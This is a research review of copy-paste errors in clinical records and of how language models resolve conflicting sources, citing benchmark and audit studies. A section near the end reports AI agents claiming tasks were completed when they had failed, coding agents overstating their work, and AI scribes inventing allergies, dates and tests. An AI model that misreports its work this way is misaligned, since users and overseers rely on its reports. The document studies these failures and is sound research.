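### How often copied text is wrong

Much copied text is correct, so the duplication figures don't give an error rate. Grattan and colleagues had a reviewer check the copied passages in 173 resident notes against test results, orders, imaging reports and the log of drugs given. The reviewer found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes.

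Of these, 320 were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The other 201, slightly more than one per note, were statements that conflicted with the rest of the record. According to one note, staff were withholding quetiapine, an antipsychotic, but the patient was still getting it. Another repeated "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had been X-rayed twice in the past 24 hours.

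These 201 conflicts meet the first two conditions for a silent override when the other source was a structured field. The study didn't examine whether anyone acted on them. It also can't show that copied text is less accurate than typed text, because the reviewer checked only the copied passages. Notes with a larger share of copied text did not have more errors overall, but they had more outdated statements (a weak correlation of 0.22).

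### Surveys, cases and lawsuits

Copying is common among clinicians, though some consider it risky. In the surveys that Tsou and colleagues collected, 66% to 90% of clinicians said they copied text. In a large survey of physicians, 25% agreed that copying makes a note more likely to lead to a mistake in care, and 82% thought the practice should continue. Surveys like these measure opinion, so the evidence of injury to patients comes mostly from individual cases.

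AHRQ PSNet describes a 38-year-old man who came to hospital after a motorcycle crash. A scan on day 6 found a little blood or fluid near the spinal cord in his neck that was not pressing on the cord. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained identical examinations, each filled in from the previous note, that included the phrase "moves all extremities". But nursing notes recorded on day 8 that he no longer pulled his legs away from a stimulus, and on day 9 that he couldn't move them and that the team was aware. The team did not scan him again until day 13, when they found a large clot compressing his spinal cord. Surgeons operated, but six months later he was still almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck.

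We can't tell how much of the delay was due to copying. The doctors may have skipped the examination, or the nurse may have told the wrong team. But the copied phrase would have misled anyone who read only the doctors' notes, and reading only those notes is common. The PSNet commentary cites a study in which doctors opened fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

A case in the review by Tsou and colleagues is closer to a silent override. A chemotherapy patient had a history of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. According to the admission note, the patient should receive heparin to prevent clots, but nobody ordered it. After the patient was transferred to another service, doctors copied the statement for five days, presumably believing that the patient was getting the drug. The authoritative source, the list of orders, contained no heparin. Shortly after discharge, the patient had a pulmonary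 embolism.

Copying can also change what the record lists as a diagnosis. Tsou and colleagues mention a case in which someone copied a family history of cancer into the patient's own problem list as cancer, an error that entered the record without any AI. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, recalls a note that used "PE" for "physical examination". Later clinicians read it as "pulmonary embolism", and the patient had an unnecessary CT scan to look for a recurrence.

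Published cases tend to be the dramatic ones, so we can't tell from them how often copying hurts anyone. A US patient safety organisation received 12 reports of copying problems between 2013 and 2015, and none involved serious harm.

Malpractice data cover only disputes that reached an insurer. CRICO, which insures Harvard's medical institutions, analysed a database of cases closed between 2017 and 2021. About 1% involved the electronic record, and about a third of those involved copied or pre-filled text, which is roughly 0.3% of all cases. Ranum's *EHRs Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits* covers claims that another insurer, The Doctors Company, closed between 2010 and 2018. Of these, 216 claims (1.1%) were related to electronic records. Copied or pre-filled text was a factor in 29 of the 216, or about 0.15% of all claims.

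One of the claims concerned a 38-year-old who saw a doctor for shortness of breath and dizziness and died of a pulmonary embolism five days later. The doctor's note was identical to one from three months earlier, including the old vital signs and the spelling errors.

These percentages are probably too low, because patients seldom learn that a copied sentence misled their doctor. CRICO's *Copy and Paste Risk* reports that the insurer is about 18% more likely to pay in cases with copied text than in other record-related cases. This could be because a doctor whose notes are identical from one visit to the next will struggle to prove that an examination took place, and not necessarily because copying caused more injuries.

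### Is it 2.6% or 35%?

Tsou and colleagues found only one study that estimated how often copying contributes to diagnostic errors, and secondary sources report its result differently. Their review gives 2.6%, as does *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs*, guidance from the Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor. Dean says copying mistakes accounted for more than 35% of the errors.

In *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013) searched records at two US health systems for primary care visits in 2006 and 2007 after which the patient needed an unplanned hospital stay or another visit within 14 days. Physicians reviewed these records, plus a random sample of other visits, and confirmed 190 diagnostic errors. In 7.4% of the 190 cases, the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes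 contributed to the error in 35.7% of the cases with pasted notes.

The percentages convert neatly into whole numbers:

| Group | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors | 190 | 100% |
| Errors where the note contained pasted text | 14 | 7.4% of 190 |
| Errors to which copying mistakes contributed | 5 | 35.7% of 14, or 2.6% of 190 |

Both percentages therefore refer to the same five cases, which make up 2.6% of all 190 errors. Dean mistakenly applied the 35.7% to all 190, which would mean about 68 cases.

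With only five cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6% through chance alone. One reviewer made most of the judgements about causes, and a second reviewer who checked a tenth of the cases agreed only moderately (kappa 0.56). The visits are also nearly twenty years old, and copying may have been less common then.

The 2.6% figure also doesn't measure how dangerous it is to copy a note. To work that out, we would need to know how often clinicians pasted text at visits where they got the diagnosis right, which the study doesn't report.

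### The case for copying

Singh and colleagues also found that failure to review earlier documentation contributed to 29 of the errors (15.3%), nearly six times as many as copying did. Doctors can harm patients by missing old information as well as by repeating it without checking.

Corby and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians and students at one US academic centre. The interviewees said that copying saved time and helped teams keep track of a patient's care, and one faculty member called the copying tools "a survival mechanism". They also thought pasting a radiology report was safer than retyping it. All of them acknowledged that copying can put errors in the notes.

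Steinkamp and colleagues make the most developed argument against banning copied text. They blame copying on the convention that every visit and every author needs a separate document. Unless someone copies it into the newest note, a fact that stays true for years gets buried in older notes that few people have time to open.

The researchers measure scatter as the number of notes a clinician must read to find 500 words of new text. Telephone notes average 42 new words, so a clinician must read about 12 of them. Notes that record a patient's history and examination on admission average 798 new words, so less than one is enough. Most types of note had either high duplication or high scatter, but not both. The researchers conclude that banning copying would reduce duplication but increase scatter. They would prefer a shared document that clinicians edit over time, with a history of every version.

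The data compare different kinds of notes, and telephone notes would be short under any rules, so they aren't direct evidence of what a ban would do. I find the argument convincing for a patient's history or a doctor's reasoning, which have no other obvious place in the record. It is weaker for allergies and current prescriptions, because the record already has a field for each.

### Remedies and their measured effects

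The UCSF researchers suggested software that would show copied and imported text to clinicians as they write but not store it in the note. Tsou and colleagues recommend that software mark copied text and show its source, and that hospitals train staff and monitor copying. The Joint Commission repeats this advice. The advice seems sensible, but neither document reports a measured reduction in errors. Some organisations told Tsou and colleagues that marking copied text slowed their systems considerably, and a note in several colours can be hard to read.

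Cheng, Wu and colleagues report in *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* that, from July 2016, software at a hospital in Taiwan blocked users from saving any progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier ones. The rate of copying fell from 35.7% to 23.7%. Readmissions for the same disease within 14 days fell from 3.5% to 1.5%, while deaths and length of stay did not change.

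A text filter seems unlikely to have more than halved readmissions, especially given the timing. In roughly the first 11 months, copying fell by nine percentage points and readmissions fell only to 2.7%. Over the next few months, readmissions fell to 0.9%, although average copying was only four points lower and was rising again. The hospital also introduced electronic medication notes for inpatients in 2017, and the study had no comparison group.

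| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Marking copied text | None reported |
| Showing the source of copied text | None reported; in 2018 Dean knew of very few organisations that used such tools systematically to train staff |
| Refusing to save very similar notes | Less copying; fewer readmissions, for uncertain reasons; share of discharge summaries finished within three days down from 93.7% to 91.8% |
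| US payment rules that stopped rewarding long notes | Somewhat less time spent writing, but notes kept getting longer, according to AHRQ PSNet |
| Purpose-built templates with training | Less bloated notes in an earlier study that Grattan and colleagues cite |

### When a language model does the rewriting

Like copy-forward, an AI summary can take a statement from an old note and put it in a document with today's date. According to the PSNet commentary, checking a block of pasted text can take longer than documenting the current examination from scratch. A clinician with a fluent AI draft faces the same temptation to sign without checking.

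The main difference from copying is that a language model usually changes the wording. Suppose Ms Lind's 2019 note had said, "She reports no known drug allergies and has taken antibiotics before without problems." If someone pasted that into a new note, the Penn program would mark it as a duplicate. An AI assistant might write instead, "No history of medication reactions, and previous antibiotic courses were uneventful." The two sentences make the same claim but share no run of ten words, so the program would count the second as new. If a hospital switched from copying to AI drafting, its duplication rate could fall while the same outdated claims kept spreading.

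Character logs would also be limited, because they could show that the assistant produced the sentence but not that the claim dates from 2019, unless the assistant recorded where the claim came from. Rewording also removes signs of copying, such as the repeated spelling errors in the malpractice case.

AI drafting could also reduce copying, because an AI scribe can draft a note from the conversation in the room instead of from an earlier note. Grattan and colleagues see scribes as a promising way to reduce the need for copy-paste, but caution that nobody has yet established how well they work in intensive care, where rounds are noisy and many people speak.

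So far, researchers have warned about old errors passing through AI summaries more often than they have measured them. Grattan and colleagues worry that copied mistakes will contaminate the output of language models. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a study of summaries at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, warns that an error or omission in a summary may affect what clinicians believe and then what they write.

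*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports an experiment on what happens when one language model reads text written by another. It concerns padded notes and "overcall", in which a model diagnoses too readily. The researchers compared distorted summaries with neutral rewordings, so that rewording alone could not explain the results. With Gemma 4 as the reading model, the quality scores barely changed, and the confidence intervals included zero.

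This may mean that the distortions did little damage, or that the scores did not reflect it. The scores rate whole documents, partly by similarity to a reference text and partly by another model's judgement of accuracy and coverage. One false diagnosis in a long summary would hardly affect such a score, so a hospital that wants to catch errors like the one in Ms Lind's summary will have to check individual facts.

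## Experiments on how language models settle conflicts between sources

Suppose the assistant that writes Ms Lind's summary is given both the 2022 allergy entry and the 2019 sentence. Real records like these make it hard to study which source a model will use and why, because it takes an expert to establish which source is right, and the sources usually differ in age, length and wording all at once. Researchers therefore write the conflicts themselves. They give a model two contradictory sources, knowing in advance which is correct, and vary one cue at a time, such as the date or the order, so that they can attribute any change in the answers to that cue.

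Three studies from 2026 used this design. In these studies, a model "prefers" a source only in the sense that its answers tend to follow that source.

### Text against numbers

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tests models with an invented risk score between 0 and 1. The model sees 16 readings taken one minute apart and a short written summary, and must predict whether the next reading will be above or below 0.5. To create a conflict, the researchers generate a second series that ends up on the other side of 0.5 and base the summary on that series instead of the one shown.

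They tested seven small open-weight models (anyone can download and run them): four sizes of Qwen3, plus Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each setting had 2,000 examples. The models were nearly always right when given only the correct source, so their errors when sources conflicted came mostly from following the wrong one.

When the two sources covered the same period and neither had a quality warning, which one a model followed depended on its family. Qwen3 models followed the numbers, and some of the larger ones did worse than guessing when the text was right. Llama and Mistral tended to follow the text, perhaps partly because they were slightly worse at reading the numbers. Gemma was the most balanced. Almost every model also gave more weight to whichever source came last in the prompt.

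The researchers then added cues about which source to trust. In one test, the sources had timestamps and covered different periods, and the more recent source was always right. Most models followed the dates well. In another test, one source either was missing half its readings or included a warning that the observations behind its summary were incomplete or corrupted. The models handled this less well. A label such as "unverified" may therefore be less effective than hoped at keeping a doubtful statement out of an answer.

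The test with dates included no misleading dates, such as the date on a new note that contains old pasted text. A model that relies on dates could use last month's copy of the 2019 sentence instead of the 2022 allergy entry.

The models did worst when the prompt included a forecast from a tool that had supposedly analysed the same observations. The forecast was always wrong. Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored close to zero when the observations came before the forecast, while Llama and Mistral models were less affected. An AI-written summary is like the forecast because both are derived from data the model can also see. But the forecast may have had so much influence because it answered the question outright, while the observations needed interpreting. A summary may therefore have less influence when the record needs little interpretation, as with an allergy entry.

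### Text against database facts

In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a knowledge graph, a source that looks more like a structured field. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple, meaning two things and the relation between them, such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City).

The researchers took questions with known answers and gave each model both triples and passages of text, with a plausible wrong answer inserted into one source. Either source alone was enough to answer 802 questions, and another 430 required the model to combine them. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that the triples and texts might conflict but gave no hint about which to trust.

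Twelve models took the test. These are the results for GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model among them, as the share of questions for which its answer exactly matched the correct one:

| Questions | Source with the error | No conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | Triples | 87.3% | 32.1% |
| Either source is enough | Text | 87.3% | 51.9% |
| Both sources needed | Triples | 58.1% | 33.7% |
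| Both sources needed | Text | 82.8% | 55.6% |

When either source was enough to answer the question, all twelve models lost more points to wrong triples than to wrong text. So models that answer directly tend to favour the short, database-like fact even when it is wrong, which is the opposite of text silently overriding a record. But on questions that needed both sources, GPT-5.1 lost about as many points to wrong text as to wrong triples, and the three models designed for step-by-step reasoning lost far more to wrong text.

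Exact matching is a strict test. An answer that lists both the right and the wrong city counts as a failure, although for a doctor it might be the most useful answer because it reveals the conflict. Zhao and colleagues also report F1, a score that gives partial credit. Listing both versions earns two thirds of a point, because the answer includes everything that is correct but half of it is wrong. GPT-5.1's F1 was 46.7% with wrong triples and 68.5% with wrong text. If we assume that every imperfect answer either listed both versions or was completely wrong, we can estimate how often each happened:

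| Source with the error | Correct version only | Both versions | Wrong version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| Text | 52% | 25% | 23% |

This estimate is rough because 13% of GPT-5.1's answers were imperfect even without a conflict. But it suggests that the model often followed the wrong source without mentioning the right one, despite the warning in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also prompted the models to reason step by step before answering. When the triples were wrong, this raised the exact-match scores of 11 of the 12 models. When the text was wrong, GPT-5.1 and other strong models improved, but weaker ones did worse. In their reasoning, models often cited the text's "detailed context" as grounds for following it.

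One of the questions depended on where Nixon died. The triple correctly gave New York City, and a generated passage gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o listed both cities when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it decided that the passage was more reliable because it was more detailed and answered only "Los Angeles", so the answer no longer showed the conflict. Clinical notes are also more detailed than the fields they contradict, so a model might favor them for the same reason.

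### Named sources and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether it matters who a statement comes from. They used invented facts about invented people, places and products, so that a model could not fall back on what it had learned in training. Each model saw two small tables, A and B, that differed in one value, such as a person's profession. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each value, then named a source for each table and measured the change:

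preference for A's source = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

The subtraction removes any leaning the model already had towards one of the values. If the probability of A rises from 50% to 65% once A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

The test covered 13 open-weight models and 7,440 pairs of tables, with each pair shown in both orders. All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. They generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users lower. This is encouraging for structured fields, as long as the prompt identifies the field as the organisation's official entry.

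Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers compared a government table with a conflicting version from social media, which they presented in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that named both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

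The models kept to the government's version when one table named both users, but all 13 switched to a user's version when that user's table appeared twice, even though the second copy added no evidence. They evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people who supported it, whereas a careful reader would give more weight to the number of people.

In another test, the models could choose "Can't be answered", which is the right response when two equally plausible tables conflict and neither has a source. Nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability of 20% or less. An assistant built on one of those nine would probably pick one version without telling the reader about the other.

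### From repeated tables to copied notes

None of the three studies used patient records. What they imply for copied notes is therefore an inference, which goes as follows:

1. About half the words in the Penn Medicine notes duplicated earlier text, so an assistant that reads a whole chart will often see the same statement several times.
2. A fact in a structured field usually appears once. Ms Lind's chart might contain one allergy entry and eleven notes that say she has no allergies.
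3. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, repetition was enough to make models follow the less official source.
4. Copying also gives old statements new dates, and the models that Carletti and colleagues tested tended to follow the more recent source.
5. An assistant may therefore repeat an outdated sentence from the notes even though the field is correct and available.

The third step is the weakest. The repeated tables were identical and shared a short prompt, and the model had to choose one answer. In a chart, the copies are scattered through thousands of words, and software might remove duplicates before the model reads the chart. An allergy entry is also short and database-like, which helped the triples in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The model may therefore favor the allergy field for its format but the notes for their repetition, and we can't tell from these experiments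 which effect is stronger.

Models in these experiments did not always favor prose. Qwen3 models followed numbers over text, and models answering directly followed triples over passages. Which source a model follows seems to depend on the model itself, the prompt and how each source is presented. A hospital that changes the model behind its assistant could therefore unintentionally change which source its summaries follow.

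A hospital can't fix this by always putting the field last, either. Carletti and colleagues found that Qwen3 models did better when the correct source came last, but in the study by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B did better when it came first. With GPT-5.1, changing the order shifted results by less than five points.

### Old models and newer medical tests

All the models in the studies by Carletti and Schuster date from April 2024 to April 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 series. The exact percentages probably don't apply to the best models of late 2026.

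The problem may persist in newer and larger models, though. When given wrong triples, GPT-5.1 matched the correct answer less often (32.1%) than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2024 (36.4%), although GPT-5.1 did better with wrong text. Within the Qwen3 family, Carletti and colleagues found no steady improvement with size.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness. It tested whether models treat two publications from one clinical trial as two independent studies. For example, a model was given a report of a trial in which the drug erenumab reduced migraines, then either a later analysis of the same trial or a report of a different trial.

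When asked directly which of the two sources was independent, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical topics. But when asked to weigh the evidence in separate calls, it counted the later analysis as independent support in all five attempts for each topic, even though that analysis shared an origin with another report.

This resembles counting a copied sentence as a second observation, except that a later trial report usually adds something new. The sample is also small. It covers only three topics, and repeated attempts at the same question mainly show that the answer is stable. The four smaller models gave mixed results, and the researchers rejected many of their outputs for formatting or quotation errors.

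*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) also tests models on medical questions, here using outdated advice. The models receive an old recommendation and evidence from a later guideline, each with its year, and must produce the updated recommendation. The failures in the title suggest that a clear date is not always enough when applying the newer evidence takes medical judgement.

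### Is "trust the field" enough?

The easiest safeguard to add would be an instruction in the assistant's prompt to trust the field over the notes. None of these studies tested that exact instruction, but some tested similar ones.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

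Krishna and colleagues got better results by telling GPT-5.5 to group reports by trial and giving it an identifier for each trial. On two further topics, the model counted a second report of the same trial as independent in four of five attempts without this help and in none with it, and it still gave credit to a trial that was independent. The identifiers probably mattered, because they gave the model something definite to group by. The equivalent for clinical notes would be a record of provenance, such as a tag on every copy of Ms Lind's 2019 sentence that identifies the original note.

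Asking an assistant which source it trusts is not a good way to check which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues asked their models to rate pairs of sources for credibility and compared the ratings with the models' behaviour when the sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models rated one source as more credible but favoured the other in conflicts.

Training can reduce the effect of repetition further than a prompt alone. The same researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice as a frozen copy of the model gave without repetition. They also trained it to keep its answers to the original question close to the frozen copy's. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 in comparisons between a government source and no source. The preference for the government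 source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, so the reduction carried over to new kinds of source. But the researchers tested one small model choosing between two tables, and they don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings.

Even a model that always followed the field would make mistakes when the field is out of date and the note is right. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system for answering medical questions in which new outside evidence can overturn an existing conclusion only if it is relevant, of good quality and directly about the point in dispute. A second check looks for the opposite mistake of keeping an outdated conclusion.

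Zhao and colleagues had the model list every candidate answer with an explanation, and then pick one. On questions that either the triples or the text could answer, this raised GPT-4o's exact-match score from 32.7% to 43.1% when the triples were wrong, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was wrong. For a medical record, the first stage may be more useful than the second. An assistant could list the field's value and the note's value, and leave the choice to a clinician.

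### Reports of finished work against the database

When an assistant can place or cancel orders, its account of what it did can also conflict with the record. Suppose Ms Lind's doctor tells the assistant to cancel the amoxicillin, and it replies that it has done so, but the order is still active. Anyone who relies on the reply will wrongly believe that she is not about to receive the drug.

Several benchmarks for AI agents can expose this. In *τ-bench* (2024), the agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. It talks to a simulated customer and can read or change the company's database only through a fixed set of functions. The designers specify the correct changes for each task. A program then compares the final database with the one those changes would produce, and the agent fails if they differ, regardless of what it told the customer. The benchmark can also check whether the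 agent's messages contain the required information, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the main score for most tasks excludes this check.

Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in *τ-voice* that the best text models score about 85% on the older tasks, naming Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A newer set of banking tasks, in which agents must find the rules in a large collection of documents, is much harder. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. These scores measure how often agents completed the task, not what they told the customer when they failed.

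*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines how often agents claim success after failing, using 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench. The agent failed in 1,730 of these runs, and in 616 of those failures its last message claimed success. One agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database contained no refund. Advani classified the messages by their wording, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

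| Type of task | Runs | Failures | Share of failures with a false claim of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

False claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail runs. Among failed runs, the share with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The telecom rate may be so low because the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only the telecom tasks allowed such checks and they also differed from the rest in other ways. Advani also had language models read the transcripts and judge whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task description. The judges tended to take confident closing messages as evidence of success.

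Having the agent record its status in a structured field doesn't solve the problem. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani analysed 1,879 failed runs by two types of agent that sometimes admitted failure, and found that the agent had written "success" in 75.8% of them. These were much older models. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of agents' progress reports, concludes that such a report is "useful as diagnostic evidence but unsafe as the sole authority" when trusted software events can establish the same fact.

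In *OfficePrism*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored responses and database changes separately on a benchmark of 420 office tasks in Chinese, such as finding the head of a department and turning on that person's out-of-office message. They tested 124 combinations of model, agent software and interface. The median pass rates were 82.6% for the database check, 74.9% for the response check and 67.9% for both together. The best combination passed both checks on 76.4% of tasks.

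Subtracting medians is imprecise, but these figures suggest that a typical agent passed the response check but failed the database check on about 7% of tasks, and did the reverse on about 15%. The response check covers the whole interaction, not just the final message, so the 7% is not a rate of false claims. The 15% includes cases where an agent left the database in the right state but gave the user a wrong or incomplete answer.

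Coding agents overstate their work and omit information from their reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent reported "All tasks complete" after its tests passed, although its code skipped some of the required database indexes in certain cases. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures omissions by asking the same questions about a task twice, once with the agent's full log and once with only its reports to the user. Accuracy was 40.7 points lower with only the reports. The gap was still 34.8 points for 30 repairs that had passed hidden tests, so correct work doesn't guarantee an informative report.

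Database checks have weaknesses too, because they can pass an agent that failed its task. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing will pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench. A check can also run on the wrong data. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays the reference solution in the agent's database and never restores the agent's version. Any score computed after that is based on the reference solution, so a failure may be recorded as a pass.

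Medical benchmarks don't always check the database. MedAgentBench has 300 clinical tasks and a server with realistic patient records, and a revised version of the agent software reached 91% success with GPT-4.1. But *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports that the benchmark never sends an agent's orders to the server. It checks that the order is in a readable format and then returns a success message. In 1,000 runs, agents issued 189 service requests, and the server contained none afterwards. *PhysicianBench* (2026) is closer to real practice because its agents can read both coded entries and clinical notes and create orders on a working record server. Researchers could use the same set-up to plant a conflict like Ms Lind's and see which drug the agent orders.

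## Audits of notes and summaries written by deployed AI systems

Researchers and public auditors have checked what AI scribes and chart summarisers write. Most audits compare a note with the conversation it describes rather than with the patient's record.

### From conversation to note

An AI scribe produces a note in four steps:

1. A phone or a microphone in the room records the consultation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
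3. A language model rewrites the transcript as a note with the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

A drug name can turn into a similar-sounding one in the transcript, and the language model can misread a correct transcript or fill a gap in it.

Some products now do more than write up what people said. Epic's assistant drafts orders and suggests billing levels. Abridge, another large vendor, is expanding from notes into insurance claims and nursing work (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*). In an earlier statement from Abridge (2025), a doctor at Sharp HealthCare in San Diego said the tool picked up conditions that clinicians were treating but might not have written down. This may make records more complete, but it also means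 that software influences which diagnoses are recorded and billed.

### Three scribes and 142 consultations

In the most detailed audit, *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, called A, B and C. No real patients took part. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians talked to actors, and another 45 were simulated American visits. The researchers wrote the other 40 and planted details in 30 of them that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes.

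Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for one particular kind of error, and the other looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these 5,898 with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any that they defensibly could. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed.

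The audit found 618 verified errors in 177 notes, so 31.3% of notes had at least one (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The 618 include repeats, because several searches could find the same mistake. Merging the repeats leaves about 265 distinct errors by one method and 352 to 529 by another.

These are the five largest groups of errors and two smaller ones that could affect treatment:

| Error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
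|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medications | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Spoken diagnosis left out (Scribe A only) | 53 | 22 | The note gave advice for gastroenteritis without naming it |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
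| Remote consultation written up with a physical examination | 42 | 10 | The note had examination findings for a rash, although the clinician had said on the phone that they couldn't examine it |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | The note recorded an ECG that reception still had to arrange |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions |

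The notes both omitted and invented allergy information. In one consultation, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note omitted the exchange while recording a new prescription. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Someone who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. If the invented allergy reached the structured field through the write path, the hospital's software would issue aspirin warnings at every later visit.

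Two clinicians checked samples of the verified errors without knowing how the panel had ruled. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also upheld all 13 candidates in their samples that the panel had rejected. Either nearly all the candidates they saw were real errors, or the clinicians tended to agree with anything that had been flagged.

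The study doesn't support a ranking of the products, because Scribe A received transcripts while B and C worked from audio. The share of notes with an error was 21.3% for A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. The planted details don't seem to have inflated the overall error rate, since the rate was 18.3% in the consultations that contained them and 43.4% in those with actors. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They have released their prompts and all 618 findings.

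### From 9.3% to 79.0% with one instruction

The researchers then tested how much the result depended on their method. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes. They changed only the review instruction and kept the model, evidence and settings the same.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate if the scribe had merely paraphrased, followed a normal convention or made a justified inference, or if the discrepancy was clinically unimportant. The instruction included the line "Default to REFUTED if you are uncertain." Under the lenient instruction, the model had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the discrepancy corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

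| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with at least one verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The instruction had such a large effect because most candidates were flaws that a careful reader would fix but a sceptic could excuse. The clearest case is text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel verified 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer verified 88.5%. The two standards were compatible, since the lenient review kept every error the panel had verified and added 889 more.

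The 9.3% and 79.0% figures are both shares of a list of suspected errors, which the researchers deliberately made long, so neither is the share of statements that scribes get wrong. The last column is closer to what a hospital would want to know, and it ranges from 28% to 97% for the same notes.

An error rate therefore means little without the instructions given to the reviewers. Fox and colleagues cite two vendors' own studies that support this. In one, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable inferences counted as supported. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. NHS England tells organisations to obtain a scribe's error rate from its supplier, but there is no agreed standard for calculating one. A hospital given a rate of 6% by one supplier and 24% by another can't tell which product is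 better. Even if both suppliers used the same standard, the comparison may depend on which standard they used. The share of candidates verified differed 4.5-fold between the three products under strict review but only 1.2-fold under lenient review, and products B and C swapped ranks.

Counts of conflicts with structured fields might depend less on the standard used, because a dose either matches the field or doesn't. In the full audit, the strict panel verified 32.2% of candidates about doses and measurements, the highest share of any category, and only 4.5% of those about plans written as done. But it still rejected about two thirds of the dose and measurement candidates, so the counts would still depend on the reviewer's judgement.

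### Other audits and a randomised trial

In earlier audits, most errors were omissions. As Fox and colleagues recount, Biro and colleagues (2025) had trainee doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial scribes, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five products, and 76% of the errors were omissions. In the census of three scribes, omissions made up only 23% of errors.

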